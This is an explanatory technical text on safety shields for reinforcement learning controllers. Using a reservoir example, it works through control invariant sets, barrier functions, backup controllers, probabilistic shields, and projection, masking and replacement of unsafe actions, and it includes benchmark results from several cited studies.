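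The thresholds also work only if storage recovers between events. A drought can leave the reservoir at 10, and if another began the next day, the river would run short immediately. With an inflow of 4 and the release held at 1, the reservoir regains the missing 36 in 12 days. After a flood, with the same inflow and a release of 8, it loses the extra 20 in five days. The designer has to assume at least that many days of ordinary weather after each event, and the shield has to give the policy little or no choice during the recovery.

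### Why a daily check is enough

The state must now include how long a drought, flood or recovery has lasted, as well as storage, because the thresholds depend on that duration. Let $V$ be a set of such states that all meet the limits. $V$ is a *control invariant set* if, for every state in $V$ and every inflow the model allows, at least one permitted release keeps the state in $V$. The safe action set then consists of all permitted releases that keep the state in $V$.

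The guarantee follows by induction. The reservoir starts in $V$. If it is in $V$ on some day, the safe action set contains at least one release, and any release from that set leads to a state in $V$ the next day. The reservoir therefore stays in $V$, and since every state in $V$ meets the limits, the limits always hold.

The drought threshold has the property required for the proof. If storage is at least $10 + 0.6(60 - k)$ and at least 0.4 flows in, releasing 1 leaves at least $10 + 0.6(60 - (k + 1))$, which is the next day's threshold.

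The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses among the safe releases, so it holds even for an untrained network that chooses at random. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version, which requires a *conformant* model, one that covers everything the real system can do that matters for safety. The model can be much simpler than reality and can allow behavior that the real system would never produce. A day with an inflow of 0.3 would break the conformance condition, and a later section covers such days.

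The set $V$ does not have to be the largest possible. Requiring at least 60 in storage on ordinary days, instead of 46, would give an equally valid proof but block more releases. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish safe actions from those that a method can verify as safe. A method may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

Sometimes the control invariant set is empty. If an inflow of 0.4 could last for ever, even a full reservoir, with 90 above dead storage, would fall to dead storage in 150 days. Every state would then lead to a violation, whatever the policy did. The guarantee therefore needs a limit on how long droughts last as well as on how dry they are. The flood threshold lowers that limit further, because storage of 80 covers a drought of only 116 days. To prepare for 120 dry days, a designer would have to assume smaller floods.

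### Searching a finite model

When a plant has more variables than the reservoir, a computer can find the set by working backwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method for a model with a finite number of states. The program treats the problem as a game against an opponent who controls the disturbances. It first marks every state that breaks a limit. It then marks every state from which the opponent can push the system into a marked state whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the *winning region*, which is the largest control invariant set of the model.

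For the reservoir with an endless drought, the first pass marks storage below 10. Each further pass raises the threshold by 0.6, because that is the least the reservoir can lose in a day. After about 150 passes, the program has marked every level up to 100. With the 60-day limit, the threshold stops at 46.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds shields for learned policies in this way. The designer writes the limits in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The paper's example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while a valve is open. To reduce wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. For closing, the designer writes this rule as a requirement that whenever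 an open valve closes, it stays closed for the next two steps as well.

A program combines the rules with a simple model of the tank into a game with 602 states and solves it. The resulting shield prevents the policy from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with nothing flowing out. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres once the valve closes. Both thresholds follow from the rules and the model without the designer writing them down, just as 46 and 80 do for the reservoir.

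Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the rules and always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some system consistent with the model and the observations so far, that action could lead to a violation that no later action could rule out.

The search takes time proportional to the size of the model, which grows quickly as variables are added. Rounding the reservoir's storage to steps of 0.2 gives 451 levels, and counting the days of droughts and floods brings the model to about 30,000 states. A model of two such dams under the same weather has about 13 million states, and a model of three has about 6 billion. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, so three dams would be close to the limit. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out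 whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the price of electricity. They also have to round in the safe direction, which for the reservoir's storage means down when planning for droughts and up when planning for floods.

Building the model is often a bigger obstacle than solving it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that connects shields to standard training programs. Users still have to write the model in a specialised language, except for a family of simple grid worlds, where the library writes it automatically.

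### Invariant sets and barrier functions

Many plants have continuous variables, such as speed and angle, that a coarse grid represents badly. The usual way to find the largest control invariant set for these plants is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which works backwards from the forbidden states much like the search above. It needs a fine grid, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid has a million points for three variables and $10^{20}$ for ten.

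Designers of larger systems use a smaller set of safe states that they can compute. They often choose a resting point, design a simple linear controller that returns the system to it, and find a region around that point that the system never leaves under this controller. At run time, the shield only has to check that an action leads to a state in the region. The check is fast, but a small region keeps the system close to the resting point.

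A control barrier function, like those in the HardNet robot experiment, describes the set with a formula $h$ that falls to zero at the set's edge. For a system that acts in steps, the limit on how fast $h$ can fall is

$$h(\text{next state}) \ge (1 - \alpha)\,h(\text{state}), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

If $h$ is zero or positive today, it will be zero or positive tomorrow, which is the same induction as before. For the reservoir on an ordinary day, take $h = s - 46$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. The condition becomes

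$$a \le q + 0.2\,(s - 46)$$

With 66 in storage and an inflow of 2, the release can be at most 6. A plain check of tomorrow's storage would allow 8. The barrier condition is stricter because it makes the policy release less as storage approaches 46.

A barrier function guarantees safety only if there is always a permitted action that satisfies its condition. Finding such a function is difficult because the designer must already know a control invariant set. For the reservoir, $h = s - 10$ does not qualify, even though 10 is the legal limit on storage. With 12 in storage and an inflow of 0.4, the condition would limit the release to 0.8, which is below the legal minimum of 1.

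### Looking ahead with a backup controller

A shield can also test each action without storing the whole set of safe states, by simulating the action for one step and then simulating a trusted *backup controller* from there. If the simulated system stays within every limit and reaches a small set that the designer has proved control invariant, the action is safe.

For the reservoir, the backup controller can release 1 a day. Suppose a drought begins with 50 in storage and an inflow of 0.4, and the policy proposes a release of 6. That would leave 44.4. If the drought lasted another 59 days, storage would fall by a further 35.4 under the backup controller, leaving only 9, so the shield rejects the proposal. A release of 5 would leave exactly 10 at the end of the drought, so the shield accepts it. The safe action set also limits the release to 5.

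When the shield rejects an action, it uses the backup controller's action instead, which the previous day's simulation has already shown to be safe. The reference governor's guarantee rests on the same argument, since the governor can always keep the previous day's target.

Each check takes more computation as the number of simulated steps grows. If the worst disturbance isn't known, the shield also has to track every state that the disturbances could lead to. A short simulation takes less computation, but the shield may reject safe actions because the backup controller doesn't have enough time to reach the known set.

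Looking further ahead can also improve performance. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) checks the policy's next several steps instead of only its next action. If any of those steps would be unsafe, a planning program looks for a better route in a simulation that includes the shield's corrections. In small grid worlds, a short look-ahead was often enough to find the best route. The safety guarantee does not depend on this planning, because the shield still checks each action before the controller carries it out.

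### When the dynamics are unknown

All these methods need a model, but for many plants the designer has only measurements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) learns the model while the policy is training. A *Gaussian process* predicts the next state from past observations and gives a margin of error, which is wide where there are few observations. The shield uses these predictions to simulate the backup controller. It accepts an action if the whole margin stays within the limits at every step and ends inside a known invariant set.

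The guarantee is therefore a probability. If each check has a risk of at most $\epsilon_t$, the total risk is at most the sum of these bounds. For 1,000 steps with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, the sum is 10%, so the probability of staying safe is at least 90%. This assumes that the margins of error are accurate. Early in training they were not yet accurate, and some violations occurred.

The table compares the shield at the end of training with CPO and PPO-Lag from the last section, and with dynamic model predictive shielding, which looks ahead using the plant's exact equations. Each entry gives the average return (total reward), followed by the probability of staying safe.

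| Task | Goodall's shield | Dynamic predictive shielding | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart at a set speed | 30.7 (1.000) | 65.1 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 91.3 (1.000) | 81.2 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Steering round an obstacle (harder version) | 22.9 (1.000) | 20.2 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
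| Driving under a speed limit | 23.0 (1.000) | 22.8 (1.000) | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

On the cart-pole task, the shield prevented every violation, but its return was 82% lower than PPO-Lag's. On the road task, the shield barely reduced the return. The hopping robot earned the full reward for not falling, but this score is misleading because the shield replaced the policy's action with the backup controller's at every step.

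The methods also started with different information. Goodall's shield was given a backup controller and an invariant set, but CPO and PPO-Lag were not. Dynamic predictive shielding had the exact equations and ran without the disturbances and sensor noise that Goodall's shield had to handle.

Goodall calculates the margins of error directly because simulating random disturbances takes too many runs when the permitted risk is small. To show with 99% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 100,000, a shield would need about 460,000 simulations without a failure, for every action it checks. (Goodall's paper gives 46,000, but the formula it quotes gives ten times as many.)

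### Training the backup controller

The hopping robot shows how much a shield depends on its backup controller. If the controller can rescue the system from only a few states, the shield has to keep the system near those states. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* describes PS2-RL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a better backup controller. The reward is $\beta^N$ if the controller reaches a small set of states proven safe after $N$ steps without breaking a limit, and zero if it fails. Because $\beta$ is just below 1, faster rescues get a higher reward.

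PS2-RL simulates each rescue by the learned backup controller before relying on it, so the controller itself doesn't need to be proven safe. A second stage then trains the main policy with a projection layer that allows only actions that leave the backup controller able to rescue the system.

The experiments used a simulated vehicle in a lane and a simulated drone flying a vertical loop. Both had to follow a path that deliberately went beyond the limits, so no safe policy could follow it exactly. The drone's loop, for example, reached 3.5 metres, above the height limit of 3 metres. The designers trained each method ten times and tested each resulting controller on 1,000 runs. The error in the table is the typical distance from the path in metres, counting only sideways distance for the vehicle.

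| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: error | Drone: safe runs | Drone: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| Multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| Barrier function | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
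| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

The learned backup controller cut the error by 45% for the vehicle and 56% for the drone compared with the hand-designed one. It could rescue the drone from 84% of the relevant states, up from 60%. In a separate test with a longer simulation, it could rescue the vehicle from 98.18% of the largest control invariant set at the one speed tested. The barrier function also kept the drone safe, but the drone flew much farther from the path because the function restricted only the thrust and did not use the drone's ability to rotate.

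Removing the projection layer after training reduced the drone's safe runs from 100% to 0%. Adding the layer only after training made every run safe, but tracking errors were 41–45% larger than when the policy was trained with it.

PS2-RL needs no grid, so the computation it needs does not grow exponentially with the number of variables. For the drone, which has ten variables, each decision took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Adding two walls nearly tripled the number of inequalities, from 110 to 312, but raised the time only to 0.82 milliseconds. However, the proof holds only if the designer knows the equations of motion exactly and nothing disturbs the system, so it would not cover a drone in gusty wind.

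### Accepting a small risk

Sometimes no action is safe in the worst case. A *probabilistic shield* instead allows an action if, with the safest choices afterwards, the chance of breaking a limit within a set number of steps is below a threshold. The number of steps has to be finite because even a tiny risk at each step makes breaking a limit nearly certain over enough steps.

Suppose droughts in the example reservoir have no fixed maximum length, but each dry day has a 5% chance of being the last. The chance that a drought lasts more than $n$ days is then $0.95^n$. To keep the risk of running short below 10%, the reservoir needs enough water for 45 days, which is a storage level of 37. Keeping the risk below 1% requires enough for 90 days, a level of 64, and no amount of storage reduces the risk to zero.

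*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) argues that small short-term risks may help a policy explore efficiently and limit its risk in the long run. In tests on Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, shielded policies broke fewer limits and performed better than unshielded ones. Koenighofer and colleagues tried several risk thresholds on a simulated delivery drone that the wind could push into buildings. With a threshold of zero, the drone took a long detour. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and collected more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

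Under a risk threshold, unlike a hard limit, taking an allowed action now does not guarantee that there will be an allowed action at the next step. If the reservoir starts a drought with 64 in storage, the risk is just under the 1% threshold. After one more dry day, even with the minimum release, storage falls to 63.4 and the risk rises slightly above 1%. No release now meets the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback rule, such as choosing the least risky action.

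Risks can also add up. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a shield that allows a risky action whenever the system could still meet the threshold by acting safely from then on. If nothing goes wrong, the shield may allow the same risk again at each later step. A policy that took a new 1% risk every month would have a 70% chance of at least one violation in ten years. Shields that keep track of past risks avoid this, but they tend to be cautious and hard to compute.

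### Uncertain probabilities

The 5% in the drought example would have to be estimated from limited records. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range that probably contains the true one. Its shield assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges.

Suppose the reservoir's records contain 200 dry days, ten of which were the last day of a drought. The estimated chance that a dry day is the last is then 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%. If the true figure is 2.4%, keeping the risk to 1% requires more than 120 in storage, which exceeds the reservoir's capacity. With ten times as many records and the same average, the lower end of the interval rises to about 4.1% and the requirement falls to about 77. More data therefore makes the shield less restrictive, but the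 requirement always stays above 64, which would be enough if the designer knew that the true figure was 5%.

The robust shield also prevents risks from adding up. It starts with a budget for the total probability of a violation and divides it among the possible next states so that their average budget never exceeds the current one, even with the worst probabilities in the ranges. For example, if a release leads to one of two equally likely states, a budget of 1% could become 2% in one and zero in the other. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield allows every policy that meets the overall limit in the worst case and blocks all others. In their experiments, a shield that used single estimates instead of ranges sometimes exceeded the permitted risk.

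### Estimating risk without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a shield, ProSh, that needs no model of the plant. It trains a network called a *critic* to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action, along with a backup policy that tries to achieve it. When following the main policy would exceed the remaining budget, the shield randomly uses the backup policy some of the time. Suppose the budget is five short days, and the main policy would lead to seven and the backup policy to two. Ignoring discounting, using the backup policy 40% of the time brings the expected number to five.

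This limits the average cost, not the cost of each run, so it is a soft limit. The guarantee also depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error is $\Delta$, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs. With an error of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 20, twice the budget of 10 that most of the experiments used.

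In practice, the costs stayed much lower. The experiments covered six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. ProSh stayed within the budget throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a short initial period on the two circling tasks. In the other two tasks, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and the budget was 5. ProSh's average cost stayed below 5, but the spread between training runs extended above it. CPO earned more reward on these two tasks but exceeded the budget. A version of Sootla and colleagues' method, which adds the remaining budget to the policy's inputs, stayed within the budget on all six tasks. It earned almost no reward on the two goal tasks but more than ProSh on one of the running tasks.

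## Correcting an unsafe action, and what this does to learning

A shield's guarantee holds for any action in the safe action set, so the designer can choose how the shield corrects an unsafe action. This choice affects how well the controller performs and how easily the policy learns. Krasowski and colleagues divide the options into replacement, projection and masking.

We can compare them on an ordinary day at the example reservoir, when storage is 50 and inflow is 2. The safe releases run from 1 to 6, but the policy can propose anything from 0 to 8.

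### Replacement, projection and masking

With *replacement*, the shield discards an unsafe proposal and uses a safe action that need not resemble it. This can be the backup controller's action, here a release of 1, or a random draw from the safe releases, which averages 3.5. Only the random draw requires the whole safe action set.

With *projection*, the shield changes the proposed action as little as possible, so 8 becomes 6 and 0.2 becomes 1. With several actions, this usually requires a solver. Krasowski and colleagues found that small rounding errors could leave the solver without a solution, so a projecting shield needs a fallback too.

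With *masking*, the policy cannot choose an unsafe action in the first place. Suppose the policy picks from a list of releases (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8) with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The mask removes 0 and 8 and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.7, so that they again add up to 1. For a continuous release, masking rescales the whole range, as the sigmoid layer did:

$$a = 1 + \tfrac{5}{8}\,u$$

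where $u$ is the proposal and $a$ the release. Krasowski and colleagues' version for several actions requires the safe set to be a box with the same centre as the full range. For the two dams with a shared minimum of 3, the largest such box allows each dam to release only between 1.5 and 2.5, which covers less than a tenth of the permitted pairs.

The three methods also give the policy different experience to learn from. An untrained policy might propose every release from 0 to 8 equally often. Projection would turn an eighth of these proposals into exactly 1 and a quarter into exactly 6, so the policy would spend over a third of its days at the two ends of the safe range. Random replacement spreads the corrected days evenly over the range, and masking keeps the relative frequencies with which the policy proposes the safe releases.

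Staying at the edge of the safe range can also leave less choice the next day. If the policy proposes 8, projection releases 6 and storage falls to 46, the drought threshold. With the same inflow the next day, the safe releases run only from 1 to 2. A random draw of 3.5 instead of the projected 6 would have left a range of 1 to 4.5.

### A benchmark of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady while random disturbances pushed it. All three methods used the same control invariant set. The researchers trained each version ten times with each of five standard learning setups. TD3, SAC and one variant of PPO chose from a continuous range of actions, while DQN and another variant of PPO chose from a list.

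No shielded policy broke a limit. The drone task showed the differences more clearly. For that task, the table gives the average reward after training (closer to zero is better), followed by the share of steps at which the shield intervened. "Replacement" means that the shield substitutes a randomly drawn action for the unsafe one, and the "penalty" is subtracted from the reward whenever the shield intervenes.

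| Algorithm | Replacement | Replacement, penalty | Projection | Projection, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, list | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |
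| Average | −0.18 (8%) | −0.16 (6%) | −0.24 (37%) | −0.21 (24%) |

Replacement did better than projection with every algorithm except continuous PPO, and it intervened much less often. Masking gave the best result of the three with TD3 (−0.16) but the worst with continuous PPO (−0.43). Random draws earned more than the backup controller's action with four of the five algorithms, although Krasowski and colleagues cite an energy management study that found the opposite.

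They suggest that projection did worse partly because it pushed the drone to the edge of the safe set, where the next safe action set was small. They did not test this explanation separately. Both tasks also reward staying near a resting point well inside the safe set, so an action at the edge was rarely the best one. But in a drought, the best release from the reservoir is often the legal minimum. Projection would raise a proposed release of 0.9 to the minimum of 1, whereas a random replacement could release 6, so replacement might well lose its advantage there.

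Even a constant penalty improved the average for both methods. Krasowski and colleagues also tried recording the corrected action in the training data instead of the proposed one. With replacement and the list version of PPO, this lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised interventions from 2% to 82%. PPO assumes its data come from the current policy, but the corrected actions do not. TD3 can learn from actions another controller chose, and with projection it did slightly better when trained on the corrected actions.

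### Action aliasing

Projection turns proposals of 0.2 and 0.9 into the same release of 1. Both proposals lead to the same river flow, end-of-day storage and reward, so nothing in the training data shows that 0.9 was closer to a safe release. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and analyses how it affects learning.

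The effect depends on where the designer puts the projection. If it is inside the policy, it is a differentiable projection layer like those described earlier. If it is inside the environment, the learning algorithm treats the shield as part of the reservoir. It records the proposed action of 0.2 and the reward that followed, but not the correction.

Both arrangements use a critic, here one that estimates the total future reward $Q$ after an action. Many algorithms improve the policy by following the critic's slope. With the projection inside the policy, the effect of a weight $\theta$ on the estimate is a product of three slopes:

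$$\frac{dQ}{d\theta} = \frac{dQ}{da}\cdot\frac{da}{du}\cdot\frac{du}{d\theta}$$

Suppose the best release today is 3, but the policy proposes 0.2 and the correction raises this to 1. The critic may correctly estimate that releasing more than 1 would be better, so $dQ/da$ is positive. But a small change to the proposal leaves the release at 1, so $da/du = 0$ and the product of the two derivatives is zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from that day. Researchers call this the *zero-gradient problem*.

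With several actions, the projection may remove only part of the signal. If the two dams propose (0.5, 1.5), the releases become (1, 2) and respond to small changes in the proposals as follows:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial u} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is *rank-deficient*, which means that some changes to the proposals have no effect on the releases. Moving water from one dam to the other changes the releases, but raising both proposals equally has no effect. If the best pair is (2, 2), training with this signal can make the two releases equal, at 1.5 each, but cannot raise their total above 3. At a corner of the permitted set, the signal disappears completely. For example, proposals near (5, 5) all become (4, 4), so the matrix contains only zeros.

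When the projection is inside the environment, training does not need $da/du$, because the critic estimates the reward directly from the proposal. A perfect critic would give the proposals 0.2, 0.9 and 1 the same value, so its slope between them would also be zero. But a real critic is approximate, usually a smooth curve fitted to proposals on both sides of 1, so it may slope upwards below 1 and move the policy in the right direction by luck. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that aliasing always weakens the signal when the projection is inside the policy, but that when it is inside the environment, the damage depends on the critic's accuracy.

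They also prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements, because the reservoir makes the same releases either way. Training is identical too for algorithms that sample actions from a distribution and make a proposal more likely if it led to a better result than expected, provided their critic reads only the state. These algorithms never need the slope of the projection, so it doesn't matter where the designer puts the projection. Aliasing still affects them, because proposals of 0.2 and 0.9 get equal credit.

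### Restoring the signal

The usual remedy with the projection inside the environment is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared correction from the reward:

$$h = w\,(u - a)^2$$

With $w = 1$, a proposal of 0.2 incurs a penalty of 0.64 and a proposal of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.01, so the critic can learn that 0.9 is better. But the penalty also changes the objective the policy maximises, so if $w$ is too large, the policy may stay away from the edge of the safe set even when the best action lies there.

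This does not repair the zero slope when the projection is inside the policy, because the reward still affects the weights through $da/du$. Designers instead add $h$ directly to the policy's training loss, which bypasses the projection. This *distance loss* moves a proposal of 0.2 towards 1, but it becomes very weak close to the edge and cannot move the proposal past 1 into the safe range.

The distance loss also doesn't count corrections that a proposal causes later. Suppose storage starts at 50, inflow is 2 each day, and the policy proposes releasing 6 on two days in a row. The first proposal is safe, so its loss is zero, but it lowers storage to 46. On the second day, the shield cuts the release from 6 to 2, a squared correction of 16. Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, an extra network that estimates the total future penalties after a proposal. It can learn that releasing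 6 on the first day leads to the correction on the second.

*Neural Frank–Wolfe policy optimisation*, which Kasaura and colleagues describe, avoids the slope of the projection altogether. It uses the critic's slope at the projected action to find the point $c$ of the permitted set that looks most promising. It then calculates a target for the policy:

$$a_{\text{target}} = P\big(u + \alpha\,(c - P(u))\big)$$

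where $P$ is the projection and $\alpha$ the step size. For a proposal of 0.2, the projected release is 1. If the critic favours larger releases, $c$ is 6, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ the target is $0.2 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.2$. Training then reduces the distance between the network's proposal and 1.2, which gives a useful signal even though 0.2 is unsafe.

Another option is to replace the projection with a different output layer. α-projection does not help for a single release, because it also turns both 0.2 and 0.9 into 1. Radial squashing turns them into 1.33 and 1.56, so the signal never disappears completely.

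### Which arrangement learns better

Markgraf and colleagues tested the arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, steadying a drone, steering a robot around obstacles to a goal, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. They trained each version seven times, tested each policy on ten episodes, and tried four weights from 0.1 to 2 for every remedy. The table gives the average return with TD3, which after training always proposes the same action in the same state, using the best weight for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

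| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the projection inside the environment was clearly better than putting it inside the policy on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several training runs with the projection inside the policy failed to converge, which is consistent with the zero-gradient problem. Both remedies inside the policy improved the average return on every task. In statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or beat the penalised environment version. The remedies had some advantage in this comparison, because each could be tuned over four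 weights and the plain versions had no weight to tune.

The best remedy depended on whether the best action was at the edge of the safe set. On the obstacle task it usually was, because the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, and the distance loss did best. On the other three tasks, staying safe and doing well mostly required the same actions, and the penalty critic was the better of the two remedies. The reservoir in a dry season probably resembles the obstacle task, since the best release is likely to be exactly as much as the shield allows.

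Putting the projection inside the policy made training 3.6 to 12.5 times slower, because such layers need a solver. With only one dam, the projection clips a single number and its slope is 0 or 1, so it would add negligible time.

On the pendulum, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 2 in the environment version lowered the return from −13 to −45, while the distance loss gave returns of about −8 or −9 at every weight. Markgraf and colleagues also tested A2C, an algorithm of the kind for which both arrangements are identical. A penalty improved its pendulum return from −177 to −25, but on the obstacle task every remedy made it worse. The heaviest penalty there was meant to prevent corrections, but it increased the shield's interventions from 57 to 100 per episode.

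Kasaura and colleagues had earlier compared such methods on simulated robots, using TD3 and SAC. One older method trains the critic only on corrected actions but then uses the critic's slope at the uncorrected proposal. In the reservoir, such a critic would have learned from releases between 1 and 6, and training would rely on its extrapolation to 0.2. Their alternative trains the critic on the proposals and treats the projection as part of the environment. This simple method performed about as well as the specialised algorithms and needed less computation, because it solves the projection only when the robot acts rather than for every training example. Differentiable projection layers did no better than the simple method and could be slow. α-projection and radial squashing were competitive with the existing algorithms and faster.

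Designers can therefore start with the projection inside the environment and a small penalty. This arrangement worked reasonably well in both benchmarks and needs no change to the learning algorithm. Moving the projection inside the policy makes sense when the policy is deterministic, the extra computation is manageable and the designer adds a remedy.

### The Lake Como simulator

The Lake Como simulator of Salaorni and colleagues uses this arrangement. It clips releases each hour to the following bounds, where $l$ is the lake level and releases are in cubic metres per second.

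| Lake level (metres) | Minimum release | Maximum release |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 or lower | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 to −0.4 | 5 | $1488.1\,l + 744.05$ |
| −0.4 to 1.25 | 5 | $33.37\,(l + 2.5)^{2.015}$ |
| Above 1.25 | $33.37\,(l + 2.5)^{2.015}$ | $33.37\,(l + 2.5)^{2.015}$ |

Users can replace the default minimum of 5 with a different legal minimum for each day of the year. The curved formula gives a maximum of 149 at a level of −0.4 metres, 211 at zero and 479 at 1.25. Above 1.25 metres the minimum and maximum are equal, so every proposal from the policy leads to the same release.

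Clipping every hour matters because the maximum changes with the lake's level during the day. If the lake starts at zero and nothing flows in, a policy's output of 211 is within the maximum only at first, and by the end of the day the maximum has fallen to about 192.

Of the five penalties in the simulator's reward, the ones for a lake that is too high or too low are fixed amounts, while the one for clipping grows with the square of the correction:

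$$-(\text{proposed release} - \text{actual release})^2$$

Without this penalty term, proposals of 0 and 4 would earn the same reward at ordinary lake levels, because the simulator raises both to 5. With it, they receive penalties of 25 and 1, before weighting. The penalty can be far larger for proposals above the maximum. At a lake level of zero, a proposal of 400 exceeds the maximum by 189 and receives a penalty of about 35,700. Training therefore strongly discourages very large proposals but gives only a weak signal about the legal minimum.

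Salaorni and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on 52 years of records and tested it on the next 13. They compared it with four simple rules, which released a random amount, the middle of the range, the maximum, or a moving average of past demand. PPO earned the highest average return, varied little from year to year and prevented overflows much more effectively than the rules.

This result is for the policy and the clipping together. The simulator corrected any impermissible proposal before releasing the water, so the test does not measure how the network alone would have affected the lake. The return also adds up all five terms, so a high return does not show how often the policy proposed releasing less than the legal minimum. To find out, a designer would have to count the clipped proposals separately for each limit, or run the policy without clipping in a simulator that can represent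 the resulting violations.

Like the output layers that enforce only today's limits, the clipping leaves it to the policy to save water for a drought.

### Training with the shield and then removing it

If a policy trains on a real plant, the shield has to be on from the start, because an untrained policy may try any action. In a simulator, the designer can choose whether to train with the shield. Krasowski and colleagues found that shielded policies performed better early in training and learned at least as fast, perhaps because they had fewer actions to explore. They also point out that an unshielded policy may sometimes learn more about the plant by trying unsafe actions.

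Training with the shield on lets the policy adapt to the corrections. A policy trained without it may rely on releasing 8 to make room for a flood, and so perform badly when the shield allows only 6. This may be why PS2-RL, described in the previous section, tracked its path less accurately when its designers added the projection layer only after training.

A policy trained with the shield on can depend on it. Because of aliasing, a policy can propose 0.2 on every dry day and still earn a perfect score, since the shield always releases 1 instead. If the operator removes the shield, the river gets 0.2. The policy has also never been in the states that the shield blocked, so its first mistake may put it in a state it never trained on. PS2-RL's drone, for example, had no safe runs once its designers removed the layer.

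Penalties can reduce this dependence. With TD3 and the projection inside the environment, Markgraf and colleagues counted 194 interventions per episode on the drone task without a penalty and 46 with the heaviest penalty. On the building task, interventions fell from 17 per episode to zero, but the average return fell from −16 to −21.

The shield never intervened in those building tests, so removing it would have changed nothing. But the tests covered only 70 one-day episodes. Even if these were independent, the shield could still be needed on up to about 4% of days (at 95% confidence), or about 15 days a year. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require the shield to stay between the policy and the plant for as long as the guarantee has to hold.

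## Letting the policy adjust a controller that already meets the limit

A policy behind a shield still proposes the whole action. In *residual control*, a conventional base controller chooses the action and the policy only adds a correction:

$$a = b(s, q) + \delta, \qquad -\Delta \le \delta \le \Delta$$

Here $b$ is the base controller's release, $\delta$ is the learned correction and $\Delta$ is the bound on $\delta$. A scaled tanh at the network's output enforces the bound.

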